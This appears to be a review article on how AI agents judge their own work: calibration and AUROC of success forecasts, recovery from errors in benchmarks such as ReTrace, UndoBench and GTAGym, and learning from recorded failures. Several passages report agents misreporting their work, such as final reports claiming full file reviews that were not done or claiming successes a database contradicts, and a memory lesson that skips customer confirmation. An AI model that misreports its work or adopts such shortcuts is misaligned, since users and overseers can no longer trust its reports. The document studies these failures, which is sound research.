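Correcting an average forecast that is 55 points too high can be easy, but it may not make the forecasts useful. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, forecasts a 77% chance of success each time and succeeds on 22. Lowering every forecast to 22% makes its calibration perfect and improves its Brier score from 0.47 to 0.17. But its AUROC stays at 0.5, the same as for the silent agent in the first section that always reported 60%, so its forecasts still can't be used to choose which patches to check.

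Another agent could solve the same 22 tasks with the same average forecast, but give 99% for each task it solves and 71% for each task it fails. A supervisor who had learned to distrust forecasts below 90% could then catch every failure.

Gemini 3 Pro was much closer to the agent that always gives the same number. After ordinary review, its AUROC was 0.51 and its Brier score was 0.65. Its Brier score would have been better, at 0.47, if it had answered 77% every time, because its estimates varied with almost no relation to the outcomes. For all three models, always forecasting the actual success rate would have produced a better Brier score than any of the assessment methods did. Nobody would know that rate in advance, but past results on similar tasks could provide an estimate.

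Yang and colleagues' data show the same problem. They rescaled each household model's confidence to match its past accuracy, without changing how its reports ranked by confidence. For Gemini 3.8 Flash's reports of progress, no change or regression, this cut the calibration error from 20.4% to 0.03%, because all the rescaled values fell into a single bin close to the model's average accuracy. The AUROC of its original confidence was 0.53 across all runs and 0.50 within a run, so that confidence carried almost no information about which individual reports were correct.

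Asking a model to look for bugs may help either by lowering every estimate, which a formula could do afterwards, or by lowering the estimates for bad patches more than for good ones. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the request lowered estimates by 12 points on failures and 11 on successes, so it added almost no information about which patches were bad. Rescaling the estimates from ordinary reviews reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when the model searched for bugs.

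For the other models, the search may have found real faults. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude. In one task, a library catalogue had to display a new identifier, and the patch failed. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success, while the bug-hunting reviewer found that a later function would still leave the identifier out and gave it 25%. But with only 22 successes for Gemini and 27 for Claude, the difference between failures and successes was not statistically significant for either model.

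### Before or after the work

The household models assessed their results more accurately after the task than before it. In the coding study, assessors who saw only the task tended to separate successes from failures better than those who reviewed the patch. The two studies measured different things under different conditions, so these findings do not necessarily conflict.

| | Household tasks (8 models) | Coding tasks (3 models) |
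|---|---|---|
| What the confidence refers to | Whether a list of met requirements is exactly right | Whether the patch will succeed |
| Who makes the final assessment | The agent that did the work | A separate agent on the same model |
| Evidence after the work | Final view of the room and full history | The patch and the changed code, but no test results |
| Calibration error, from before to after | Fell for all 8 | Rose for GPT, fell for Gemini, nearly unchanged for Claude |
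| AUROC, from before to after | Rose for 5, fell for 3 | Fell for all 3, none significantly |

The household result mainly concerns accuracy. An agent that forecast complete success can look at the room, see the bread on the floor and correct its list. Its confidence may still be no better at separating right lists from wrong ones, and for Luna, Gemini and MiMo the AUROC fell. The household results are therefore mixed on discrimination, the measure behind the coding result. The coding result is also weak. Claude had the largest difference, 0.64 before the work and 0.55 after it, and even its confidence intervals overlapped widely.

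AUROC also has a different meaning in each study. A household agent that expects to fail can list the requirements it will miss and be 95% confident in that list, which counts in its favour if the list is right, whereas a coding assessor that expects failure has to give a low number.

The evidence available after the work probably matters most. A household agent can usually see whether the lights are on, and perturbations create facts that nobody could have predicted. But much of the difficulty of a software repair may be apparent from the request and the existing code. The patch adds information, but it can mislead a reviewer who finds it plausible and can't run it.

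Using a separate assessor doesn't fully explain the coding result. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten models forecast their own success after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repairs, so each model could draw on its work so far. Only four, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning, separated successes from failures significantly better at the end than after the first call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

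Both the household study and Kaddour and colleagues' study also mix two abilities, knowing which tasks are hard and knowing whether a particular attempt is going well. To separate them, an experimenter can run the same agent on the same task several times and compare its confidence in successful and failed attempts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* made this comparison for a small Qwen model trained to forecast its own success. From the first step, the model could predict which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. A forecast made before the work starts can be accurate just by identifying which tasks are hard.

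### Final reports on work not done

Even complete evidence helps only if the agent consults it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to review sets of files and report how they had scoped the review. The researchers then compared each final report with the record of which files the agent had opened. They tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and every set of files was small enough to fit in the models' context windows.

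In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, although reading a single distinctive line counted as touching a file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 did best on this measure, but 59% of its reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. The agents could have reported accurately by checking their claims against their own record of tool calls, without forecasting anything or judging the quality of their work.

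Agents may make fewer false reports when someone else can check the result. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed runs on τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The agent ended by claiming a success that the database contradicted in 45% of airline failures and 47% of retail failures. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result, the figure was 3%. The telecom tasks differ in other ways too, and Advani cautions that the comparison doesn't establish the cause. Running the same tasks with and without the customer's ability to check would be a fairer test.

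### Whether models update their view of themselves

An agent that is repeatedly overconfident might learn from experience to judge its abilities in general more accurately. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models nine programming contracts in a row. A model could decline a contract, or accept it and gain $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model had a 50% chance of being able to complete any given one, and they showed the model the results of those it accepted.

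By the ninth contract, every model still predicted success more than half the time on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, but its stated chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. It became more cautious, but its AUROC didn't improve, meaning it got no better at recognising which contracts it could complete.

*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, December 2026) reports a quick experiment in which newer models estimated their own score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Recent models guessed too low, and Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores. The models' estimates barely changed when Variengien let them search the web and write code to test their own abilities. Most of the changes came when a model worked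 out its training cutoff and concluded that it must have been released later, so it was revising its guess about which model it was rather than learning from its performance.

These low estimates are consistent with the coding agents' overconfidence, because a model can underrate its general ability and still overrate a particular patch that looks right. Variengien suggests that models base their view of themselves more on descriptions of earlier models in their training data than on their own behaviour. They may also misunderstand what scores on the index mean. Asking them to place other well-known models on the index would help distinguish these explanations. If they placed the others accurately but still misjudged themselves after testing their own abilities, unfamiliarity with the scale could not be the reason.

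## Returning from a wrong state

A model can correct a mistake in its reasoning by writing a better line, but when a mistake has changed files, settings or positions, its effects remain until a further action undoes them. An agent that correctly reports dropping its bread, for example, still has to pick it up. Some agents notice a mistake and don't act on it, like the Claude Haiku agent that kept building a farm it had just called a mistake. An agent that does try to fix a mistake may not know what it changed, or may have no way to change it back.

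Suppose an agent charges a customer for a subscription and the connection times out. Sending the request again is the right repair if it never arrived, but it charges the customer twice if the charge went through and only the confirmation was lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated both situations with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, using software that automatically repeated failed calls. Excluding trials that the agent would have failed without the fault, the agents recovered in 78% of trials when the fault came before anything had changed, but in only 21% when the change had already taken effect. The test had only 12 workflows. Because the software made the retries, the figures show the effect of blind repetition rather than how well the models judge a situation.

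Delay also makes repair harder. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents take over a computer task either right after a mistake or one, three or five steps later. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 55.1% of the tasks when it took over immediately and 33.5% after a five-step delay. They suggest that the extra steps move the computer further from the goal and leave a misleading history for the agent to read.

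### Replaying the rest of a successful run

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested whether agents can restore an earlier state themselves. Their framework, ReTrace, uses agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard on two existing benchmarks, OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena. It has five steps:

1. The agent attempts the benchmark's tasks, and the researchers keep its successful runs.
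2. They replay the actions of each run three times and keep only the runs that succeed every time.
3. They replay a run up to a chosen step, which becomes the target state. The same model, now under instructions to go off course, then takes one wrong action, or up to five in a longer version.
4. The agent acts from the wrong state for a limited number of steps.
5. The researchers replay the remaining actions of the original run and check whether the task still succeeds.

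The second step guards against unreliable replays. A recorded click stores only a screen position, so a pop-up or a slow window can make a replay go wrong even if nobody has interfered with it.

The last step, running the original actions, can reveal changes that a screenshot would miss. Suppose the task is to replace every "colour" in a document with "color". While off course, the agent turns on "match case" in the search options and closes the window. The document looks the same, but when the original actions run, they skip every "Colour" at the start of a sentence, and the task fails.

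ReTrace also requires the restored screen to match the target almost exactly. When the replay and the screenshot disagreed, human judges agreed with the screenshot 61.2% of the time and with the combined test 81.2% of the time. The 81.2% supports the combined test less than it seems, because that test requires both parts to pass and so always returns "failure" when they disagree. The figure is therefore the share of these cases that the judges also called failures. The judges' guidelines also told them to put visual similarity first, which makes them a poor check on hidden changes.

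### Left to continue or told to go back

Bang and colleagues tested five agents in two conditions. In the first, the agent continued its task under instructions that didn't mention an error. In the second, the instructions said that an error had occurred, showed a picture of the target state and told the agent to return to it. Agents in the first condition rarely recovered. Bang and colleagues report that the instruction to return raised recovery more than tenfold, and by 17.86 percentage points on average.

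A rise of 17.86 percentage points is a tenfold increase only if the starting rate is below about 2%. In further OSWorld runs without the instruction, most of the agents recovered more often than that. The table shows their recovery rates with limits of 2, 4, 5 and 10 steps.

| Agent, not told to go back | 2 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
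| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The tenfold figure therefore probably describes particular agents and settings rather than a typical one.

Another odd result is that three of the agents did worse when they had more steps. Bang and colleagues conclude that extra steps don't resolve the agents' difficulty with recovery. But an agent that undoes its error and continues the task would produce the same pattern. It may be back at the target state after two steps and past it after ten. Its final screen then no longer matches the target, and the replay repeats work the agent has already done. An agent told to go back also knows to stop when it gets there. Recording whether each agent passed through the target state, and whether it eventually finished the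 task, would show how many of these cases are real failures to recover.

Still, some of the difference probably comes from agents not using an ability they have. Bang and colleagues found that, in runs without the recovery instructions, the agents' written reasoning bore little resemblance to those instructions, which suggests that the agents seldom tried to go back. When told to restore the target, UI-TARS did so in 27% to 32% of the shorter cases, depending on the settings. Even with the instruction, EvoCUA-32B succeeded in at most 4.4% of the shorter OSWorld cases and 20.6% of the longer ones, so its ability seems weak, not just unused. Bang and colleagues suspect that training on runs that only move forward has weakened recovery in such specialised agents, though the agents they compare also differ in other ways.

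A task should test the agent both when it is left to continue and when it is told to go back, because neither condition is enough alone. If an agent fails when left to continue, the experimenter can't tell whether it was unable to restore the earlier state or never tried. An agent that succeeds when told to go back may still carry on from the wrong state in ordinary use, where nobody points out the error. ReTrace's instruction combines notice of an error, information about what the right state looked like and a request to restore it. Adding these one at a time would show which of them the agent was missing.

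The comparison should also include a neutral message, because any reminder might make an agent more careful. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected tool failures into software tasks and compared recovery advice with a neutral reminder. In the three main comparisons, the advice changed the success rate by −8.33, 0.00 and +1.06 percentage points, although missing results leave the last two inconclusive. Revised advice later raised the success rate by about 10 points on related tasks. Whether prompting gets an agent to recover therefore depends on what the prompt contains.

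### Whether recovery raised final success

Bang and colleagues first estimated how much perfect recovery could achieve. They took 83 OSWorld runs that EvoCUA-32B had failed, restored an earlier state by replay and let the agent try again from there. Going back to the step before the error worked better than starting over, especially when the agent had few retries. Going back to a random earlier step also worked better than starting over, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from keeping the good work.

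When the agents had to restore the state themselves, the results were mixed:

| Tasks completed on OSWorld | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.27% | 71.81% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.76% | 41.56% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.25% | 15.74% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.88% | 51.55% |

These averages come from two runs each, and the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. A separate experiment with three runs gives better evidence of a benefit: Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 39.38% to 44.26% when the recovery prompt included its history up to the target step, and by smaller amounts with other kinds of context. In all of these experiments a different model, Qwen3.6-Plus, decided when an error had occurred and how far back to go, so the gains don't depend on the agent's own judgement of its work.

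Poor recovery can do harm because the agent carries on as if the recovery had worked. After each attempt, the researchers cut the agent's history back to the target step and told it that the environment had been recovered, even if the attempt had failed. In one task, the agent had to change a document's font to Times New Roman. The recovery left a terminal window covering the font menu, but the agent scrolled down to look for the font as if the menu were still open. Like the household robot whose key had silently fallen, the agent was acting on false information, but here the information came from the recovery procedure. Allowing more recovery attempts helped Qwen3.5-9B and UI-TARS, but tended to take EvoCUA-32B further off course.

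### Recovery as renewed progress

An agent can often recover from an error without restoring an earlier state. For example, a driver who misses a turning can take the next one. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) measure this kind of recovery in *GTAGym*, using 150 tasks based on missions in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. In 565 of 900 runs by six models, they could identify and categorise the first error that mattered to the task.

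A run counts as recovered if, within the next ten decisions, the agent completes the task or makes renewed progress in two consecutive steps without breaking the task's original rules. If the recording ends too soon or the evidence is unclear, the run counts as not recovered. By this definition, 179 of the 565 runs (31.7%) recovered.

| Ability at fault | Typical error | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
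| Perception | Confusing two markers on the map | 19.6% of 112 |
| Planning | Leaving out a required step | 30.2% of 96 |
| Calibration | Steering for too long | 36.3% of 157 |
| Regulation | Braking too late on the approach | 35.5% of 200 |

Steering errors have visible results. In one run, GPT-6-Astra drove onto the verge after steering left for 0.8 seconds, then used much shorter inputs to get back into its lane. An agent that has misread the map, however, may see nothing wrong, because it interprets each new screen using the same misreading. The shooting tasks could also explain some of the low recovery rate for perception errors. Many of them allow only one shot, so an agent that misidentifies its target and fires cannot recover.

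GPT-6-Astra recovered from 65.7% of its errors and GPT-6.1-Sol from 49.3%, while the other four models recovered from 22% to 26%. But each model was recovering from its own errors, and a stronger model may make errors that are easier to repair. Starting every model from the same wrong state would make the comparison fairer.

### Starting from another model's failure

*Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), from the agent-building company Letta, describes a test of this kind. Letta had GPT-4o mini attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, in which an agent works by typing commands, and kept the failed runs. Other models then took over what GPT-4o mini had left behind, such as broken code and half-finished edits. Five models from 2025 averaged 26.3% on the original benchmark but 11.2% when they started from these failures. Selection may explain some of the drop, since the tasks that GPT-4o mini failed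 were probably harder than average.

The ranking also changed, with Claude 4 Sonnet falling from first on the original tasks (34.8%) to third on recovery. GPT-5 came first on recovery despite scoring only 20.2% on the original tasks. *Recovery-Bench* concludes that recovering from the state left by a failed attempt is distinct from performing well on a fresh start. Five models are a small sample, but the reversal shows that a model's success rate from a clean start can be a poor guide to how well it recovers.

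Recovery-Bench also varies what the new agent knows about the failed run. Models did worse than on the original tasks when they inherited only the altered files, worse still when they also received a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full record. Letta infers that mistakes in the record misled the models, although in principle it should have helped them by showing what was changed and in what order.

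The test measures how well an agent fixes another model's mistakes rather than how well it judges its own work. It also doesn't separate the effect of the mistakes from the difficulty of taking over a task halfway through. *ContinuityBench* suggests a way to do so. It interrupts a run, resumes the task from the same point with varying amounts of context, and compares the result with an uninterrupted run. An experimenter could hand over some runs that were going well and some that had gone wrong, and measure how much worse agents did on the second group.

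### Recovery by trial and error

An agent can recover from an error without recognising that it made one. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, annotated 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help. In 172 of these recoveries (24%), the annotators found no point at which the agent had recognised the error, either in words or through an action clearly aimed at correcting it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent keeps switching between two product pages although it already knows which product fits the budget. It eventually picks the right one, but gives no sign of having noticed that it was in a loop.

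Bu and colleagues' results show the same gap between awareness and success. GUI-Owl-7B showed awareness of the error in only 5.9% of cases, yet it completed 28.7% of the tasks when it took over immediately after the mistake. Qwen3-VL-Plus showed awareness in 65.4% of cases and completed 55.1% of the tasks. A model judged awareness from what the agent wrote just after taking over, so it would have missed cases where the agent noticed the error later or didn't mention it. Despite this limitation, the results show that awareness and task completion need to be measured separately.

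One way to tell whether an agent is responding to an error or following a habit is to put it in the same state with a different request, for which that state is correct. For example, an agent might close an open settings window that is unrelated to its task. If it closes the window just as often when the user has asked it to change a setting, it is following a habit.

Environments can also help distinguish self-correction from trial and error by using actions with lasting effects, so that each attempt leaves a trace. UndoBench logs every charge, message and file change, not only the final state. In four of its workflows, when the first attempt had already made the change, following a rule to check for this before repeating the action led to recovery in 75% of trials, compared with 43% for blind repetition. The experimenters wrote that rule, but if they left the decision to the agent, the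 log would show whether it checked first or kept trying until something worked.

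## Learning from recorded failures in later attempts

An agent that has fixed a mistake may repeat it in a later attempt, because the fix changes something in the environment, such as a file or a booking, but not the agent. To do better next time, the agent has to carry something over from the failed attempt, usually a written lesson. An experimenter can test the lesson by giving the agent a later attempt in which the same mistake is possible. Showing that the lesson caused any improvement is harder, because the agent could also succeed by luck or by remembering a fact.

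### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known form of this idea. An agent attempts a task, and an evaluator (a program or another model) scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, a language model reads the record and writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The environment then resets, and the agent retries the task with up to three of its latest reflections in its context.

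They tested the method with GPT-3 on 134 tasks from ALFWorld, a house simulated in text, where the agent might have to find a spatula or chill a tomato. The agent completed 130 of them within 12 attempts per task. A comparison agent that got the same resets but wrote no reflections stopped improving after six or seven attempts and finished about 22 percentage points lower, so extra tries don't explain the whole gain.

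On questions that required combining several Wikipedia passages, reflections added 8 points beyond what the agent gained from seeing the record of its last attempt. On 50 hard programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% without help and 68% when it wrote its own tests and reflected on the failures, a difference of four problems. When it reflected without running tests, it solved 52%, because it could not tell which programs were already correct and introduced errors into some of them. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent showed no improvement after four attempts, so Shinn and colleagues stopped the experiment.

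### What a better score leaves open

In one of the ALFWorld examples, an agent succeeded after drawing the wrong lesson from its first attempt. The agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1 and picked up the mug, but then walked to desk 2 and tried to switch on the lamp from there, which did nothing. In its reflection, it blamed the order of its search and planned to find the lamp before the mug next time. It also noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went to desk 1, again took the mug first, and switched on the lamp.

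The agent had misdiagnosed its failure and didn't follow its own advice. Knowing where the lamp was probably helped it succeed, but that knowledge would be useless in another house. An experimenter who saw only the failure, the thoughtful reflection and the success would conclude that the agent had learned from its mistake.

Agents may also ignore their recorded lessons. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) tested this by altering agents' stored experience and checking whether their behaviour changed. The agents reliably depended on raw records of past attempts but often overlooked or misread condensed summaries. One reason was that what the model had learned in training was already enough for some tasks.

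A bad lesson can also raise the score. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that many updates that seemed useful contained unsafe shortcuts or applied too broadly. For example, the flight agent from the first section might complete more bookings after learning to skip the customer's confirmation. But a correct lesson may leave the score unchanged if the agent gets past one obstacle and fails at the next.

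### Whether, where and why an attempt failed

*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent's diagnosis of recorded failures separately from its behaviour in later attempts. It contains 1,821 recorded episodes, each a complete attempt at a task, from text adventure games (Jericho), ALFWorld, two other simulated environments, web shopping and group travel planning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked up to three main failures in each episode, and a human expert settled their disagreements. The two models often disagreed about the type of failure, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.23 and 0.64 depending on the task, so the reference answers required some judgement.

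The first test asks a model three questions about an episode:

- **Detection:** does the agent's performance have room for improvement?
- **Localisation:** in which steps did the important failures occur?
- **Diagnosis:** given the correct steps, what type of failure was it, and what caused it?

Huang and colleagues tested two models from 2025, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1, on these questions. Both detected the failure in about 94% of cases, but this is weak evidence of good judgement. Every episode in the collection contains a failure, so a model that always answered "yes" would get full marks. The Jericho prompt also states the agent's score and the maximum, so the model only has to compare two numbers.

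The other questions were much harder. Huang and colleagues counted an episode as fully correct only if the model detected the failure, named steps that overlapped closely with the reference, and identified the cause. Both models met this standard in less than 30% of episodes. The difficulty also depended on the task. In travel planning, where an episode has only six or seven steps, the steps GPT-4.1 named matched marked failures almost exactly, but it missed some failures and scored just 0.29 out of 1 for describing the cause. On Jericho, with nearly 100 steps per episode, it scored 0.74 for the cause but was much worse at locating the failures.

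### Facing the same failure again

In the second test, an agent processes a recorded episode that contains a certain kind of failure, as if the episode were part of its own past. It then processes zero, four or nine other episodes without that kind of failure. Finally, it takes over a test episode that Huang and colleagues cut just before a similar failure occurred, so that the agent reaches a situation in which it can make the mistake. The test has 3,564 such cases.

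The failure avoidance rate is

test cases in which the agent avoids the target failure / all test cases

To decide whether the agent avoided the failure, a program compares the environment's responses with the original ones. The agent has avoided a single-step mistake if no response after the cut matches a response from the original mistake. It has repeated a longer failure, such as walking in circles, if any stretch of the same length reproduces at least half of the original responses. This check resembles the repeat rate for trick questions in an earlier section, but here the agent gets a new situation and a record of an old failure.

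The table shows the results on Jericho. The score is the average percentage of the game's points that the agent earned.

| Method | What it carries over | Qwen3-32B: score | Qwen3-32B: avoidance | GPT-4.1: score | GPT-4.1: avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Nothing | 23.5 | 30.1% | 25.5 | 31.3% |
| RAG | Similar past episodes | 25.0 | 29.0% | 27.9 | 22.2% |
| ReMem | Memories that it reviews and consolidates | 23.8 | 43.1% | 28.2 | 30.7% |
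| MemRL | Memories chosen by past usefulness | 24.5 | 31.8% | 31.0 | 29.6% |
| Reflexion | Written lessons | 23.0 | 31.9% | 27.7 | 30.0% |
| EvoTest | Memories and a rewritten prompt | 23.2 | 38.1% | 26.4 | 31.7% |
| AutoSkill | Stored skills | 23.6 | 30.8% | 25.8 | 32.2% |

With Qwen3-32B, the scores span only 2 points, but ReMem avoided 13 percentage points more of the target failures than ReAct, which has no memory. Huang and colleagues conclude that avoidance can reveal learning that the score does not, since a Jericho agent needs a long run of correct moves to earn more points. Agents often avoid a particular mistake without having learned anything, so ReAct's 30.1% avoidance rate serves as the baseline, much as resampling does for second answers.

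GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern. All six methods with a memory raised its score, but none raised its avoidance by more than a point, and four lowered it. Its higher scores apparently didn't come from avoiding these particular failures.

The success and avoidance rates diverged further on BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms. Qwen3-32B with ReMem completed 33.5% of its tasks, far more than with any other method, yet it had the lowest avoidance rate, at 14.6%. The two rates need to be read together because an agent can avoid a past failure by doing something equally useless, or repeat the failure and still recover.

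### Whether a correct diagnosis helps

Huang and colleagues also compared how often agents avoided an earlier failure with how the model had answered questions about it, using only failures traced to a single step. The agents avoided the target failure in 48.5% of cases when all three answers were right, compared with 37.3% otherwise. But when the model had correctly located the failure, whether or not it knew the cause, the agents avoided it in 34.6% of cases, compared with 39.6% of the remaining cases.

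The published figures also allow a sharper comparison. Of the 745 cases with the right place, 363 had the right cause as well. Subtracting them leaves 382 cases in which the model found the right place but gave the wrong cause:

| Model's answers about the earlier failure | Target failure avoided |
|---|---|
| Right place, right cause | 48.5% |
| Right place, wrong cause | about 21% |
| Wrong place, or failure not detected | 39.6% |

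Huang and colleagues suggest that an agent can't use the location of a failure without knowing its cause, and that the location alone may mislead it. For instance, an agent that identifies the right step but the wrong cause might give up a sensible action and keep the habit that made it fail.

These are correlations, though, and they pool six different tasks. Qwen3-32B avoided more than half of the target failures in web shopping whichever method it used, but less than 30% in ALFWorld. If correct diagnoses came mostly from tasks with easily avoided failures, the same correlations would appear even if diagnosis made no difference. The analysis also seems to use the model's answers to the three questions, which show whether it could diagnose the failure but not whether the lesson it stored was right. An experiment could settle both points by taking the same failure and storing a correct diagnosis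 in some runs and a plausible but wrong one in others.

### Forgotten lessons and rigid ones

Huang and colleagues report that agents forget early lessons as unrelated episodes accumulate. In the easiest version of the Jericho test, where the test episode is a shortened copy of the one containing the lesson, EvoTest's avoidance rate fell from 48.1% with no unrelated episodes to 16.7% with nine. The rate for ReMem, which selects what to keep, barely changed, from 37.0% to 36.4%.

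But ReAct has no memory to forget, and its avoidance rate also fell, from 23.3% to 8.3%, so the test cases with more unrelated episodes were probably harder. EvoTest's advantage over ReAct shrank from 25 percentage points to 8, but four of the six methods had a larger advantage over ReAct after nine unrelated episodes than after none. The percentages for nine episodes also seem to come from only 11 or 12 cases (8.3% is one in twelve), so the evidence for forgetting is weak.

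There is better evidence that agents apply lessons too rigidly. When the lesson came from a different Jericho game and the agent had seen nothing else, all six memory methods scored below ReAct's 23.9. AutoSkill avoided 46.2% of target failures, the most of any method, but had the lowest score, 17.6. Learning what not to do seems to have made it play worse. When nine unrelated episodes came between the lesson and the new game, four of the six methods scored slightly above ReAct, perhaps because more varied experience made the agents rely less on a single lesson.

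Two reflections on *Detective*, one of the Jericho games, show the difference between a rigid lesson and a general one. The first is always to go north from the Chief's office and never to enter the restaurant before checking the mayor's home. The second is to examine any object a character hands over, read documents, and avoid exits that have led to death before. Only the second could help in another game. An experimenter can tell the two kinds apart by changing the game's layout while keeping the cause of the failure the same.

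### Other agents' failures and an imperfect label

BenchTrace's recorded episodes come from many models and methods, and human annotators helped when an agent got stuck. Giving every tested agent the same episodes makes the comparison fair, but each agent usually learns from another agent's mistakes. The planted-error experiments showed that a model may correct an error presented by a user but leave the same error uncorrected in its own reply. BenchTrace therefore measures learning from recorded failures in general, and self-evaluation is only one case of this. Adding a condition in which each agent works from its own failed episodes would show whether the results still hold.

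The avoidance label is also imperfect. A person and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged 180 test cases to check it. They agreed on 132, and the program's label matched their shared judgement in 81.8% of these (kappa 0.538, moderate agreement). The match was better for mistakes in a single step (88.6%) than for failures of strategy (74.2%). These figures exclude the 48 disputed cases, which were probably the hardest to label. Depending on how the program did on those, its agreement with the person alone could be from 60% to 87%.

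Errors of that size matter when methods differ by only a few points. They matter less if they affect all methods equally, but a method that makes agents behave in unusual ways may cause more errors in a program that looks for matching responses.

### Rewarding the lesson for its effect

An experimenter can reward a lesson for its effect on later attempts rather than for its content. Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, set up a task they call In-context Training, with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B. One copy, the actor, attempts a batch of three or five tasks with a certain system prompt (its standing instructions). The other, the reflector, reads the records of these attempts and rewrites the prompt. The actor then gets one attempt at each new task, so a remembered answer is of little use.

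To train the reflector, Shalev and colleagues have it write several candidate prompts after each batch and replay the same batch with each of them. If the batch has k tasks, a candidate's reward is

(1/k) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ)

where r₁ to rₖ are the actor's rewards on those tasks under the new prompt. Reinforcement learning then makes the reflector more likely to write prompts like those that beat the group's average. The actor's weights stay fixed, so any improvement has to come through the prompt.

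Replaying the same tasks could teach the reflector to write down their solutions. Shalev and colleagues therefore instructed it to write for future tasks and tested it on types of task it never saw in training. In ALFWorld, they trained it on tasks such as heating or cleaning an object and tested it on cooling an object or moving two. They also tested it on unseen types of task in MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games. Their software library, MetaGym, turns an ordinary test environment into one for reflectors, in which each action is a new system prompt and each observation is a batch of recorded attempts.

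The table shows the actor's success rate on unseen task types. Each reflector wrote ten prompts per run, and its score is the success rate of the best one, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | First prompt | Untrained reflector, batches of 3 | Trained, batches of 3 | Untrained, batches of 5 | Trained, batches of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: cool and place | 13.3% | 42.4% | 49.2% | 38.8% | 48.0% |
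| ALFWorld: move two objects | 27.7% | 34.6% | 42.5% | 28.3% | 41.2% |
| MiniHack: dark room | 35.0% | 48.4% | 51.9% | 42.8% | 48.1% |
| MiniHack: read | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.4% | 32.2% | 40.0% |
| MiniHack: put on | 24.8% | 26.6% | 30.0% | 22.8% | 34.1% |
| MiniHack: zap | 10.4% | 18.8% | 14.1% | 23.1% | 27.8% |

The trained reflector did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Results varied considerably between runs, so some of the smaller differences could be chance, but such a consistent advantage is fairly strong evidence that training helped. The gain over the first prompt is less certain, because Shalev and colleagues chose the best of ten prompts using the same held-out tasks that provide the reported score. This favours prompts that scored well by chance, and the first prompt was not selected this way.

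Between 32.5% and 55% of the best prompts came from rounds after the fourth, the longest sequence used in training. The paper concludes from this that prompts kept improving, but six of the ten rounds came after the fourth, so about 60% of the best prompts would have come from those rounds by chance even without improvement. The ALFWorld results with batches of three are more suggestive, because a quarter of the best prompts came from the last round, compared with the tenth expected by chance.

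Training a reflector in one environment and testing it in another gave mixed results. A reflector trained only on MiniHack, with batches of five, beat the untrained reflector on four of the six types of ALFWorld task. Success at heating an object rose from 21.9% to 40.6%. The MiniHack reflector did about 4 to 5 percentage points worse on the other two types. With batches of three, it did worse than the untrained reflector on all six. Shalev and colleagues suggest that small batches contain too few successes to learn from.

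In-context Training comes closer to meta-reflection than Reflexion, where the agent only has to fix its last attempt at the same task. The reflector has to find what several failures have in common and change how the actor approaches new tasks, much like the flight agent that decided to look up the fare class first. But many of its lessons are facts about the environment; one lesson for a cooling task was to look for the fridge. The reflector got better at learning from failures because the researchers trained it, not because it noticed a weakness in its own lessons.

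### RetroAgent

In *RetroAgent*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train one model both to act and to reflect. After each attempt, the model estimates how much of the task it completed, predicts whether it succeeded, and writes a lesson. The estimate can earn the model a reward for partial progress even when the attempt fails. The lesson goes into a memory, and the model later retrieves lessons that come from similar tasks, that preceded past successes, or that it has rarely tried.

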